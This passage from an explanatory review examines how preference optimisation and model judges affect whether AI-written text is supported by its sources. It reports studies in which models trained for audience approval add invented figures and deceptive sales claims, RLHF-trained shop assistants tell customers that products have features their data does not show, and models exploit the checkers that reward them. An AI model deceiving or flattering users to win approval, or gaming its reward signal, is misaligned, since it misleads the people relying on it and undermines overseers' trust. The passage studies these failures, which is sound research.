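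Williams attributes this to summaries adding plausible claims that the source doesn't contain. If a summary explains how a drug works and the trial record doesn't, nothing in the record contradicts the explanation, and the classifier may score it as supported. Entailment classifiers are meant to label such a claim neutral, so this would be an error in this classifier that stronger ones might not make. Averaging the sentence scores may also have contributed.

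Williams then used the same measure to test a remedy, adding related research abstracts to the models' prompts. The average entailment score rose by 0.0125 (p < 0.0001), but with 1,800 pairs of summaries, even a tiny change can be statistically significant. We can't conclude from the higher score that the summaries contained fewer unsupported claims.

Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, found that their judge model's errors were concentrated in one label. They studied how recent GPT models weaken or withdraw authors' claims when revising scientific papers, and wanted to know whether the original claims were overstated. They had DeepSeek-V4-Flash compare 482 claims with a summary sheet of each paper's methods and results. It labelled 52% as supported and 5% as overstated or contradicted.

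Two PhD students then labelled 40 of the claims without seeing the judge's verdicts. Both students agreed with 9 of the judge's 12 "supported" labels, but they did not both agree with any of its 12 "overstated or contradicted" labels. Overall, the judge matched both students on 17 of the 40 claims. No judge could have matched both on more than 30, because the students agreed with each other on only 30 (kappa 0.66). Liao and colleagues had deliberately oversampled the rare labels, so 17 out of 40 is not an estimate of the judge's overall agreement with people.

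Liao and colleagues drew no conclusions from the judge's labels, though using them would have affected the findings. By those labels, GPT models softened overstated claims at least twice as often as supported ones. This looked like good evidence that the models were correcting exaggeration. To find out whether they were, the researchers had two other PhD students check a smaller set of claims against the full papers.

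In a related task in the same study, another model inserted 441 sentences of known types into the papers' paragraphs, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash had to find the ones that added a qualification with no basis in the original. It caught 97% of these and wrongly flagged 6% of the others. Planted errors don't require annotators because the right answer is already known, but a model that finds them may still be unable to judge whether real claims go beyond their evidence.

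### How wording can change a verdict

Preference optimisation changes the tone of a text, so it matters whether tone alone affects a checker's verdicts. Wu and colleagues tested this with 11 open models that check claims against tables and figures from scientific papers. Each claim came with the original evidence, which supported it, and an altered version, which refuted it. Another model rewrote the claims in various styles, with instructions to keep the facts the same. Each checker judged each claim ten times, and the researchers recorded the share of "support" verdicts.

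Even when the evidence refuted the claim, cautious rewriting raised this share for all 11 models, by an average of 2 to 9 percentage points. Inserting a single cautious word, such as "seemingly", raised it by 1 to 4 points. Rewriting a claim to impress reviewers tended to lower it. When the evidence supported the claim, this rewriting significantly lowered the share for six of the 11 models, by up to 6.5 points.

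Overall accuracy mostly held steady because the ten verdicts on a claim were usually close to unanimous, so a small shift did not change the majority. Still, between 2.4% and 16.8% of verdicts flipped, depending on the model, the style and the evidence. Wu and colleagues do not report how many would flip if the same claim were checked again unchanged, so rewriting may not have caused all of these flips.

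It is also hard to change a claim's tone without changing its meaning. A claim that a language model "excelled" at writing received nine "support" verdicts out of ten, but none after it was rewritten to say that the model reached "peak performance", which is arguably a stronger claim. Similarly, "roughly 30%" is easier to support than "30%". Human raters judged that 81.8% of the rewrites they saw had kept the meaning. When Wu and colleagues removed rewrites that put a cautious word just before a number or comparison, the shifts for the checker they examined remained about as large, so some of the effect seems to come from style. It is unknown whether the effect is equally large for checkers that read text sources.

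### How checker errors distort a comparison

A change in a checker's error rates can look like a change in support. Let u be the true share of unsupported sentences, Se the sensitivity and Sp the specificity. The share that the checker flags is

m = Se × u + (1 − Sp) × (1 − u)

The first term is the share of sentences that are unsupported and caught by the checker, and the second is the share that are false alarms. Suppose sensitivity and specificity are both 0.80, close to GauntletScore's averages. If 10% of sentences are unsupported, the checker flags 8% of all sentences correctly and 18% wrongly, for a total of 26%. The table compares this starting point with two possible results of optimisation.

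| Case | Truly unsupported | Sensitivity | Specificity | Flagged | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before optimisation | 10% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 26.0% | 31% |
| After: support gets worse | 20% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 32.0% | 50% |
| After: only the style changes | 10% | 0.80 | 0.74 | 31.4% | 25% |

If the true share of unsupported sentences doubles, the measured share rises by 6 points. If the true share stays the same but the new style makes the checker reject more supported sentences, the measured share rises by 5.4 points. A researcher could hardly tell these cases apart from the measured shares alone.

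Even when its error rates are constant, a checker understates the size of a real change, though it can show the direction correctly. The measured change is the true change multiplied by (sensitivity + specificity − 1), which is 0.6 here, so a true rise of 10 points appears as a rise of 6.

When most sentences are supported, false alarms affect the measured unsupported share much more than missed errors do. With 10% of sentences unsupported, a 6-point fall in specificity adds 5.4 points to that share, while a 6-point fall in sensitivity removes only 0.6. Sensitivity would have to fall from 0.80 to 0.50 to completely hide a true doubling from 10% to 20%.

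GauntletScore's results vary enough to suggest that error rates can change much more than in this example. If 10% of a text's claims were unsupported, GauntletScore would flag about 10% of all its claims at the error rates for news summaries, but about 35% at the error rates for Wikipedia claims. Those datasets differ in their sources and annotators as well as their style, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of optimisation. It does show that researchers shouldn't apply error rates from one kind of text to another.

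If the rates are known, rearranging the formula gives the true share:

u = (m + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

For the text in which only the style changed, using the correct specificity of 0.74 gives an estimate of 10% unsupported claims. Using the old value of 0.80 gives 19%, so the corrected estimate would wrongly suggest that unsupported claims had nearly doubled. The correction only works with error rates measured on the optimised text itself.

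### Safeguards

Scoring outputs with a held-out checker, one not used in training, can expose a model that has learned to exploit the checker that rewarded it. The held-out checker should come from a different model family, because related models are more likely to share mistakes. But a different developer doesn't guarantee different errors. In tests by Leung and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed more often than any other pair of judges, giving the same verdict in 93.6% of decisions. Wu and colleagues found that cautious wording moved all 11 of their models in the same direction, although the models came from five families, so a second checker might repeat such an error.

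Repeating the original check is even weaker validation, because a judge can make the same mistakes each time. In another part of their study, Liao and colleagues used DeepSeek-V4-Flash to identify the claims that a rewrite had retracted. A second run agreed with the first at a kappa of 0.87, but a different model, Qwen3-32B, agreed with it at only 0.35.

Shared errors make human labels necessary for text from both before and after optimisation. At least two people should label the sentences, so that their agreement can be measured, and they shouldn't know which version a sentence comes from. Directly measuring a fall in specificity from 0.80 to 0.74 would take about 770 labelled supported sentences from each version for an 80% chance of detecting it.

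Labelling separate random samples of flagged and passed sentences is more efficient. In the example above, half of the flags are correct if support has worsened, but only a quarter are correct if only the style has changed. A hundred labelled flags from the optimised text would usually be enough to tell these cases apart. To estimate the true share of unsupported sentences, researchers also need the passed sample, which shows how often the checker missed them. They can then weight the unsupported share in each sample by the proportion of all sentences that the checker flagged or passed.

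Researchers should report a checker's sensitivity and specificity for each version of the text, instead of a single F1 score or accuracy, because the direction of the checker's errors affects how strong the evidence is. If a checker is more lenient with cautious wording and training has made the text more cautious, a rise in measured support is weak evidence of improvement. A fall would be more convincing, because it would have occurred despite the checker's bias.

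## Do readers and model judges prefer supported text, and why does that matter for optimisation?

Whether optimisation lowers support depends largely on whether the people or models comparing answers tend to prefer less supported ones. Researchers have looked for this tendency in ratings of commercial answer engines, votes by the public and experts, and judgements by models.

### Ratings of early answer engines

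In early 2023, Liu and colleagues audited the answer engines Bing Chat, NeevaAI, perplexity.ai and YouChat. They sent each one 1,450 queries, including past Google searches, new questions from Reddit and essay questions from an Oxford college's entrance exam. Annotators rated each answer's fluency and "perceived utility" (how helpful and informative it seemed) on five-point scales before they checked its citations.

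The 34 annotators rated the answers' perceived utility at 4.50 out of 5 on average. Yet citations fully supported only 51.5% of the sentences, and only 74.5% of citations supported the sentence they accompanied.

| Engine | Perceived utility | Citation precision | Citation recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 4.34 | 89.5% | 58.7% |
| NeevaAI | 4.48 | 72.0% | 67.6% |
| perplexity.ai | 4.56 | 72.7% | 68.7% |
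| YouChat | 4.62 | 63.6% | 11.1% |

Bing Chat had the most accurate citations and the lowest utility rating, while YouChat had the least accurate citations and the highest rating. The correlation between citation precision and perceived utility is −0.96, but it comes from only four engine averages, and the utility ratings span just 0.28 points. The engines also differed in other ways, such as NeevaAI declining to answer 22.7% of the queries. Recall doesn't follow the same pattern as precision, because utility ratings rose with recall among the three engines other than YouChat.

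Liu and colleagues suggest that copying explains the result for precision. A page almost always supports text copied from it, but the copied text may not answer the question. When they asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, Bing Chat copied statements about biological evolution. Its wording was also the closest to its sources. It scored 44.1 on BLEU, which is based on shared word sequences, while the other engines scored 22.3 to 30.0. If this explanation is right, annotators disliked answers because they were irrelevant, not because they were supported, and an engine that found more relevant pages could improve on both measures. The copying program that Gao and colleagues tested had a similar weakness.

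### Public votes and expert votes

Votes between two answers to the same question are closer to the data used to train reward models. For *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected 12,652 such votes on a public website where anyone could ask a question and compare answers from two anonymous search-based models. For 780 conversations, they downloaded the cited pages and had Gemini 2.5 Flash label whether each citation supported, contradicted or was irrelevant to its claim.

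*SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) ran a similar site for questions about scientific literature and collected 20,832 votes. The initial voters were 102 researchers, each with at least two peer-reviewed publications and an hour of training for the task. Another model, o4-mini, sorted the citations into those that supported the text and those that were irrelevant or contradicted it.

Both teams extended the Bradley–Terry model to include features of the answers. In this version, the log-odds that a voter prefers answer A to answer B are

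q_A − q_B + γz

where q_A and q_B are the overall strengths of the models that wrote the answers, z is the normalised difference between the answers on some feature, and γ is a coefficient that shows how strongly the feature is associated with votes. With γ = 0.29 and two equally strong models, a lead of one unit in z raises A's chance of winning from 50% to about 57%.

| Feature of the answer | γ in Search Arena | γ in SciArena |
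|---|---|---|
| Number of citations | 0.209 | 0.039 |
| Supporting citations | 0.29 | 0.155 |
| Irrelevant citations | 0.27 | −0.154 (includes contradicting) |
| Contradicting citations | Not significant | Counted with irrelevant |
| Length | 0.334 | 0.141 |

On Search Arena, irrelevant citations had almost the same positive association with votes as supporting ones. On SciArena, supporting citations went with more votes, and irrelevant or contradicting ones with fewer. The coefficient sizes aren't strictly comparable between the sites, because each feature was scaled by how much it varies in that site's dataset. But the difference in sign suggests that voters on the two sites treated poor citations differently.

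Expertise is a more likely explanation for this difference than access to the sources. Search Arena had clickable citations and an expandable list of references, and SciArena's voters also had access to the cited papers. A researcher asking about a familiar field may know the cited papers, or notice from a title that one is out of place. Someone asking about an unfamiliar subject would have to open and read the pages, and the vote data don't show how often anyone did.

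The irrelevant citations on Search Arena were also easy to miss. Miroyan and colleagues found that models sometimes cited a page on a related topic, or made a claim that differed only subtly from the page's content. Zhao and colleagues examined 100 cases in which voters disliked both answers or a leading model lost, and identified conflict with the cited papers as one of five common faults.

The researchers' votes were fairly consistent. In a sample of 400 comparisons, a second expert agreed with the original vote 82% of the time. When researchers judged a pair again at least two weeks later, they made the same choice 94% of the time. On Search Arena, experts agreed with users on 68% of a sample of 100 votes, excluding ties. Miroyan and colleagues expected some disagreement because only the person who asks a question knows exactly what they want.

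Differences in method may also have contributed. SciArena gave both models the same retrieved passages and converted their answers to plain text with a uniform citation style, so there were fewer superficial differences to influence voters. Models, which make mistakes, produced the labels for both sites. If Gemini sometimes confused supporting and irrelevant citations, the two Search Arena coefficients would be more similar than they should be. Length could also explain part of both coefficients, since voters favoured longer answers, which tend to contain more citations of every kind.

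Search Arena's voters also responded to the type of website cited. After controlling for the number of citations, Miroyan and colleagues found small positive coefficients for technology sites, community blogs and social media, and a small negative one for Wikipedia (−0.071). They suggest that Wikipedia articles are often too broad for the question, or out of date for questions about current events.

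### The number and variety of citations

Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, examined expert votes more closely. They used 12,249 comparisons from SciArena and 169 from ResearchQA, a dataset of research questions whose human judges came from a pool of 31 PhD annotators. They estimated how an answer's chance of winning varied with the number and diversity of its citations, after accounting for its length and how much of its content was missing from the other answer. They did not measure whether the cited papers supported the answers.

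Diversity here is the Shannon entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, where p is each source's share of an answer's citations. If an answer has eight citations spread evenly over four papers, its diversity is 2. If five go to one paper and one to each of the other three, it is about 1.55.

Experts preferred answers with more diverse but fewer citations. On SciArena, a one-standard-deviation increase in an answer's relative citation diversity was associated with a 1.8-point increase in its chance of winning, while the same increase in relative citation count was associated with a 3.5-point decrease. On ResearchQA, the changes were +11.7 and −6.5 points, but the sample was small, so the 95% confidence interval for diversity is wide (5.3 to 18.0 points).

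Hou and colleagues found a negative result for citation count, while Zhao and colleagues found a small positive coefficient in SciArena. Both results may hold, because Hou and colleagues hold diversity constant, so a higher count in their analysis often means more citations of the same papers. Experts may like additional papers but dislike repeated references to the same ones.

Some ResearchQA answers also contain visible citation errors, either numbered citations with no entry in the reference list or entries that the text never cites. A one-standard-deviation increase in these mismatches was associated with a 10.1-point fall in an answer's chance of winning.

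### Model judges without the sources

Developers often use model judges because expert votes are expensive. Hou and colleagues gave the same pairs of answers to four open models released in 2024 and 2025. Three were general-purpose, and the fourth, Skywork-Critic, was trained to judge answers. Each judge received every pair in both orders but had no access to the cited papers. The table shows the change, in percentage points, in a SciArena answer's chance of winning when each relative feature increases by one standard deviation.

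| Judge | Citation diversity | Citation count | Length | Unique content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | +1.8 | −3.5 | −1.2 (not significant) | +4.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +7.5 | −2.1 | +10.1 | +11.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | +5.2 | +1.4 (not significant) | +11.1 | +13.5 |
| Qwen3 30B | +6.2 | −0.4 (not significant) | +9.4 | +18.0 |
| Skywork-Critic 70B | +7.0 | −12.8 | 0.0 (not significant) | +9.2 |

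All four judges favoured diverse citations more strongly than the experts did, but they differed on the number of citations. The general-purpose models also favoured longer answers, for which the experts showed no reliable preference. Even when the judges were told to ignore length, at least 97% of each judge's decisions stayed the same. Replacing one judge with another could therefore change what a model learns, even if both judges agree with people about equally often.

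On ResearchQA, none of the judges reliably penalised mismatches between the text and the reference list. A judge could have found these by comparing the two, without opening any source.

Hou and colleagues then tested the judges by altering the reference list of one answer in each ResearchQA pair, leaving the text and its citation numbers unchanged. They made four kinds of change, in separate tests:

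- They replaced the publication years with years in the future.
- They replaced the publication years with incorrect past years.
- They shuffled the words in each title.
- They rearranged the web addresses so that they no longer matched the titles.

The first three changes reduced every judge's preference for the altered answer by 5.9 to 20.1 percentage points. Rearranging the web addresses would send readers who followed the links to the wrong papers, but it reduced the preference by only 2.0 to 4.0 points, and the reduction was statistically significant for just two judges.

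The judges were therefore sensitive to the reference list, but not always sensibly. For every judge, incorrect past years reduced preference more than future years did, although a future publication date is obviously wrong. When a judge had originally preferred an answer in both orders, shuffling the titles made it choose the other answer at least once in 36–46% of cases. These tests changed the references but not what the answers said or which papers they had used, so they don't show how the judges would treat unsupported claims.

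Zhao and colleagues tested how often model judges agreed with expert votes on 2,000 SciArena comparisons, excluding ties. The best judge, OpenAI's o3, matched 65.1% of votes and the weakest matched 57.5%. Random guessing would match 50%. Newer models may do better, but without the sources they still couldn't directly check whether those sources support the text.

### How a preference changes average support

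A simple model shows how these preferences affect training. For a given prompt, suppose the starting model writes draft y with probability π₀(y). The draft has a preference score r(y) and a support score s(y), which is the share of its sentences that the sources support. Training maximises the average preference score minus a KL penalty with weight 1/λ, so a higher λ means stronger optimisation.

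The best possible solution to this problem reweights the original drafts:

π_λ(y) = π₀(y) exp(λr(y)) / Z(λ)

Here Z(λ) is the average of exp(λr) over the starting model's drafts, which makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Average support after reweighting is

E_λ[s] = E₀[s exp(λr)] / E₀[exp(λr)]

where E₀ is an average over the starting model's drafts and E_λ is an average over the reweighted ones. Differentiating with respect to λ gives

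dE_λ[s]/dλ = E_λ[rs] − E_λ[r] E_λ[s] = Cov_λ(r, s)

Average support therefore changes at a rate equal to the covariance between preference and support. If preferred drafts tend to be less supported, the covariance is negative and support falls. Replacing s with r in the formula gives the variance of r, which is never negative, so the average preference score cannot fall as λ increases.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a version of this result for any bounded measure of a model's behaviour. They use it to study sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's false belief, but it also applies to support. They also show that the total change from the starting model is exactly Cov₀(s, exp(λr)) / Z(λ), where Cov₀ is the covariance among the starting model's drafts.

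Suppose the model has four equally likely drafts, and the more popular ones are less supported.

| Draft | Preference score r | Support s | Probability at the start | Probability at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1.0 | 25% | 3.2% |
| B | 1 | 0.9 | 25% | 8.7% |
| C | 2 | 0.8 | 25% | 23.7% |
| D | 3 | 0.5 | 25% | 64.4% |

At λ = 1, the average preference score has risen from 1.50 to 2.49 and average support has fallen from 0.80 to 0.62, because the model writes draft D much more often. The drafts themselves have not changed. The initial covariance is −0.20, so a constant rate of change would have reduced support to 0.60. The actual fall is slightly smaller because the covariance shrinks to about −0.13 as D becomes dominant. With stronger optimisation, average support approaches D's score of 0.5.

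Best-of-n sampling has a similar effect. If the model draws two of these drafts at random, possibly the same one twice, and keeps the one with the higher preference score, average support is 0.70. With four draws, it is 0.60.

If the covariance is positive, there is no trade-off. Suppose the support scores are reversed, so that A scores 0.5, B 0.8, C 0.9 and D 1.0. At λ = 1, the average preference score still rises to 2.49, but average support now rises from 0.80 to 0.94, so a developer could improve support just by optimising for preference.

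### When the direction changes

The covariance in the formula is calculated over the reweighted drafts, so its sign can change during optimisation. Suppose there are four drafts with support scores of 0.2, 0.8, 1.0 and 0.6, ordered from least to most popular. The least popular is a poor answer with mostly invented claims, the second most popular is careful and fully supported, and the most popular is embellished.

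| Strength of optimisation (λ) | Average preference score | Average support |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (starting model) | 1.50 | 0.65 |
| 0.5 | 2.08 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 2.49 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 2.84 | 0.65 |
| Approaching infinity | 3.00 | 0.60 |

At first, optimisation mostly removes the poor answer, so support rises along with preference. Later, it mainly replaces the careful answer with the embellished one, and support falls below its starting level. A developer who checked support only early in training would miss this decline. Shapira and colleagues note that rare drafts with extremely high scores can cause such a reversal, because they gain weight as optimisation gets stronger.

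The effect also depends on how much support varies among the drafts. If each draft is either fully supported or not, and a share p is supported, the initial rate of change in p is

p(1 − p) × (average r of supported drafts − average r of unsupported drafts)

If unsupported drafts score half a point higher on average, the share of supported drafts initially falls at a rate of 0.08 per unit of λ when 80% of drafts are supported, and about 0.005 when 99% are. The share therefore falls more slowly at first for a model that rarely writes unsupported drafts, although strong optimisation can remove this protection if those rare drafts score much higher.

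### Estimating the effect in practice

None of the studies of ratings and votes directly measures the covariance that matters for optimisation, which is between preference and support across drafts that one model writes for the same prompt. Liu and colleagues found a correlation across different engines, which could be negative even if annotators preferred the better supported answers from each engine. Search Arena and SciArena come closer because they compare answers to the same question, but those answers come from different models.

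Still, the votes suggest that optimising for preferences could raise or lower citation precision, depending on whose votes are used. Suppose one draft has four citations, all supporting its claims, and another is identical except for two additional, irrelevant citations, so its citation precision is 67% instead of 100%. The Search Arena coefficients would favour the second draft, while the SciArena coefficients for supporting and irrelevant citations would favour the first.

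A developer can estimate the covariance before training by sampling several drafts for each prompt and scoring them for both preference and support. Drafts should be compared within each prompt and the results averaged over prompts, so that differences between easy and hard questions don't distort the estimate. In experiments on sycophancy, Shapira and colleagues found that a similar comparison of reward scores predicted the direction in which behaviour changed. But real training only approximates the ideal reweighting, and the covariance can change sign as optimisation continues, so the developer would need to repeat the measurement during training.

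## What happens to support when a model is trained to win over an audience?

Two experiments from 2025 tested how training on an audience's preferences changes a model's writing by comparing the same models before and after the training. Unsupported claims usually became more common, but the increase ranged from about one text in a thousand to more than half of the answers in some tests. Similar training is already used on the social network X for AI systems that write notes correcting misleading posts.

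### Selling, campaigning and posting

The sources in *Moloch's Bargain* were Amazon's descriptions of electronics, biographies of candidates for the US Congress, and news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. For each task, El and Zou used 1,024 sources for training and another 1,024 for testing. In every prompt, they instructed the model to stay true to its source. In the social media prompt, for example, they requested a post that would get the most likes "while staying faithful to the facts".

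The 20 personas in the simulated audience included Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and an embittered actor from the film *Galaxy Quest*. El and Zou repeated the experiments with a second audience, whose members were defined only by age, sex, education level, income level and whether they lived in an urban or rural area.

They trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, in two ways. Rejection fine-tuning trains the model on whichever of its two drafts most personas preferred, along with the reasoning it wrote before that draft. Text feedback, a method that El and Zou introduced, also trains the model to predict what each persona wrote about the drafts. For a source a, its loss is

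−log π(m* | a) − λ Σ log π(tᵢ | a, m₁, m₂)

where π is the model's probability, m₁ and m₂ are the drafts, m* is the preferred one, tᵢ is persona i's comment and λ is 1. Rejection fine-tuning uses only the first term. The comments can identify which part of a pitch appealed to a persona, while a vote covers the whole pitch. Neither term depends on whether the preferred draft agrees with the source.

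To look for harmful side effects, El and Zou gave GPT-4o each source and text with a yes-or-no question, which they call a probe. Three of their five probes bear on support:

- For sales, the probe asks whether the pitch involves an unfair or deceptive commercial practice, in wording based on American consumer law.
- For elections and social media, it asks whether the text introduces any number or quantitative claim that the prompt does not explicitly contain. El and Zou call this "disinformation".

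The other two probes look for populist language and encouragement of unsafe behaviour, which a text can contain without departing from its source.

The number probe is only a rough measure of support. It misses invented quotations and events. It would flag George Harrison's age in a text based on the passage that gives his date of birth, even though the passage supports that figure. It also flags true numbers from outside the source, which are unsupported but hardly disinformation.

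### The wins and the unsupported claims

El and Zou report that a 6.3% increase in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, a 4.9% gain in vote share with 22.3% more disinformation, and a 7.5% rise in engagement with 188.6% more disinformation. The gains are percentage points above an even split, so the model trained for sales won 56.3% of its contests with the untrained one. The increases in harm are relative to low starting rates.

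The table gives the results for the main audience. "Flagged" is the share of texts that failed the probe, averaged over three rounds of grading.

| Task | Model and training | Win rate against untrained model | Flagged before | Flagged after | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 50.1% | 0.91% | 1.43% | +57.1% |
| Sales | Qwen, text feedback | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% | +39.6% |
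| Sales | Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 56.3% | 2.28% | 2.41% | +5.7% |
| Sales | Llama, text feedback | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% | +14.0% |
| Elections | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 52.4% | 5.70% | 6.97% | +22.3% |
| Elections | Qwen, text feedback | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% | +26.8% |
| Elections | Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 54.2% | 5.08% | 6.41% | +26.2% |
| Elections | Llama, text feedback | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% | +26.2% |
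| Social media | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 55.4% | 1.66% | 3.97% | +139.2% |
| Social media | Qwen, text feedback | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% | +188.6% |
| Social media | Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 52.8% | 7.78% | 6.64% | −14.7% |
| Social media | Llama, text feedback | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% | −28.9% |

Only the social media pair comes from a single trained model. In the sales pair, the gain comes from Llama with rejection fine-tuning and the harm from Llama with text feedback. In the election pair, the gain comes from Llama with text feedback and the harm from Qwen with rejection fine-tuning.

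The evidence for the sales figure is very weak. A rise from 2.28% to 2.60% is about three more pitches out of 1,024. In two of the three rounds of grading, the trained and untrained models both scored 2.54%, so the whole 14.0% increase comes from the remaining round. The evidence for the social media figure is much stronger. Qwen's flagged posts rose from about 17 to 49 out of 1,024, and the three rounds of grading gave nearly the same result.

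After training, Llama's social media posts won more often, and fewer of them contained new numbers. This may be because Llama's preferred drafts tended to contain fewer invented figures, in which case preference and support covaried positively. In sales, Qwen's win rate barely changed, but its flagged pitches still increased by about four or five in 1,024.

With the second audience, misrepresentation in sales rose by an average of 18.0% and disinformation on social media by 9.2%. The average change in election disinformation was 0.0%, so the rise seen with the first audience may well depend on that set of personas. Qwen with text feedback again produced many more flagged posts (2.70% before, 4.79% after), so that result doesn't depend on one set of personas.

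The second set of experiments also indicates how noisy these rates are. The untrained models had no contact with either audience, so their rates should be about the same in both sets. But 7.78% of untrained Llama's social media posts were flagged in one set and 5.86% in the other. That 1.9-point gap is larger than any change in the sales or election rows of the table.

### Did the unsupported claims win the contests?

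El and Zou call their finding a bargain, "competitive success achieved at the cost of alignment". Their figures suggest that unsupported claims were mostly a by-product of the training rather than the reason the models won. Llama with text feedback gained 5.9 points in sales, while the share of its pitches that were flagged rose by 0.3 points. Even if every additional flagged pitch had turned a certain loss into a certain win, those pitches would explain only 0.3 points of the gain. By the same reasoning, additional flagged texts could account for at most 3.1 of the 7.5 points that Qwen gained with its social media posts. The probes miss some unsupported claims, so the true contribution could be larger, but better wording probably explains much of the success.

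The published examples suggest that the by-product arises because training leads models to add details, which make a text more vivid but can be wrong. An untrained model's pitch for a watch case did not mention the case's material. After rejection fine-tuning, the pitch mentioned "high-quality materials", and after text feedback it described the case as silicone, a detail that was not in the description. An untrained model's post about a bombing in the Pakistani city of Quetta gave no casualty figures. After rejection fine-tuning, the post correctly gave at least 78 dead and 180 injured, but after text feedback it gave 80 dead.

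The probes count texts with an unsupported claim, not the share of claims that are unsupported, so the rates depend partly on how many claims each text makes. Suppose a model gets 1% of its figures wrong. About 2% of posts with two figures each will contain an error, compared with 4.9% of posts with five. A model could therefore produce a rise like Qwen's just by including more figures, with no change in its accuracy per figure. El and Zou don't report how many figures the posts contained.

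Telling the models to stay truthful did not prevent these increases. But El and Zou gave every model the same instruction before and after training and tested none without it, so its effect is unknown. The rates might have been higher without it.

### People and probes

GPT-4o mini played the simulated audience, whose choices may not match those of real customers. El and Zou tested this for one model, Llama with text feedback, by showing people 49 pairs of sales pitches. The participants chose the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), close to its 55.9% win rate with the simulated audience. The significance test treats the choices as independent, even though the same 38 people made all of them. The agreement is still good evidence that the gain in sales appeal was real.

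The results from human participants are not evidence that people reward unsupported claims, because the participants did not see the product descriptions and, at a rate of 2.60%, only about one of the 49 pitches from the trained model would have been misleading. El and Zou suggest that real users might penalise fabrications because they have outside knowledge. They also point out that if AI assistants start to shop on people's behalf, the real audience will be a model too.

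Another objection is that GPT-4o may have reacted to the trained models' more promotional style. To validate the probes, people labelled 20 texts for each one. The sales probe caught 8 of the 10 texts they judged misleading and flagged none of the other 10. But with only ten texts to test for false alarms, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 26%. A rate of 1% would account for nearly half of untrained Llama's flagged pitches, and a rise of 0.3 points in that rate would account for the entire increase after text feedback. The sales probe is also the most likely to be affected by style, since it requires a judgement about deceptiveness, and phrases like "high-quality materials" are a grey area. The social media result for Qwen is more credible because whether a number appears in an article is a more concrete question.

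### Training a shop assistant for satisfaction

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger effect. The title uses "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech produced with indifference to truth. The researchers tested Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) that rewarded the models for users' immediate satisfaction.

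In the main test, the model plays a shop assistant. It sees a table of features for three products, while the customer sees only the prices and asks for a specific feature, such as an OLED screen. The table lists the cheapest product as having the feature, lists it as lacking the feature, or leaves this unspecified, with 1,200 scenarios for each case. Another model then records what the assistant said about the feature.

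This tests support directly, because the table is the source. The percentages below show how often the assistant said the cheapest product had the feature.

| What the table says about the feature | Llama-2-7b before | Llama-2-7b after | Llama-3-8b before | Llama-3-8b after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 76.5% | 94.5% | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Unspecified | 22.3% | 79.1% | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Absent | 18.8% | 70.9% | 11.8% | 67.9% |

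After training, the assistants answered yes most of the time, whatever the table showed. They became more accurate when the feature was present and much less accurate otherwise. Across the three conditions, the share of Llama-3-8b's answers that matched the table fell from 71% to 44%. However, Llama-3-8b less often said that an unspecified feature was absent (5.8% of the time, down from 16.8%), whereas a general loss of accuracy should have increased errors in both directions.

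After training, the models still seemed able to identify the facts. Liang and colleagues also asked each model in a multiple-choice question whether the product had the feature, and took the probability of "yes" as the model's belief. Their Bullshit Index is 1 − |r|, where r is the correlation between this belief and what the assistant told the customer. It rose by about 0.29 after training, so the answers depended less on the belief. The index measures how weakly the answers depend on the model's own belief, not whether they match the table. A model that always said the opposite of what it believed would score close to 0, as would an honest model.

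These rates are far higher than those in *Moloch's Bargain*, partly because Liang and colleagues built a conflict between honesty and customer satisfaction into the scenarios. Customers are most satisfied to hear that the cheapest product has the feature they want, so an honest answer often disappoints them. Ordinary questions would not always create that conflict. It is also unclear how the judge classified hedged answers. In one example, the trained assistant said that two televisions with unspecified panels "could potentially deliver" deeper blacks, and it is debatable whether that counts as claiming an OLED screen. The human validation did not cover this classification, but hedging alone is unlikely to explain rises of more than 50 points.

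### Unsupported claims and mere rhetoric

Liang and colleagues also used OpenAI's o3-mini as a judge to detect four kinds of misleading language in answers to the shopping task and two other benchmarks. BullshitEval has 2,400 scenarios for 100 kinds of AI assistant, and Political Neutrality has questions about political opinions, rights and conspiracy theories. On the shopping task, the share of answers with a perfect satisfaction score rose by 48%, to more than 80%. The table gives the reported increase in each kind of misleading language.

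| Kind of language | Shopping | BullshitEval | Political Neutrality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unverified claims | 55.6% | 9.4% | 4.2% |
| Paltering | 57.8% | 7.9% | 4.1% |
| Weasel words | 26.8% | 9.9% | 9.8% |
| Empty rhetoric | 39.8% | 9.4% | 6.1% |

Of the four, unverified claims are closest to unsupported ones. One trained assistant told a customer that all three microwaves had a quick-start button, although the table did not specify this for the cheapest one. But the judge checks whether confident claims have sufficient evidence, not whether they disagree with a particular source. Answers to political questions often have no source to be faithful to.

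Paltering means using true statements to mislead. An assistant told a customer who required a HEPA filter that the cheapest vacuum cleaner "may" meet the requirement, and that it was bagless and good value. It left out that the table did not specify the filter. A support checker could pass most of these statements because it checks only the claims that appear in a text and would miss the omission.

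Weasel words ("some studies suggest") and empty rhetoric concern only style. They could even raise a support score, since a vague sentence needs less evidence than a precise one.

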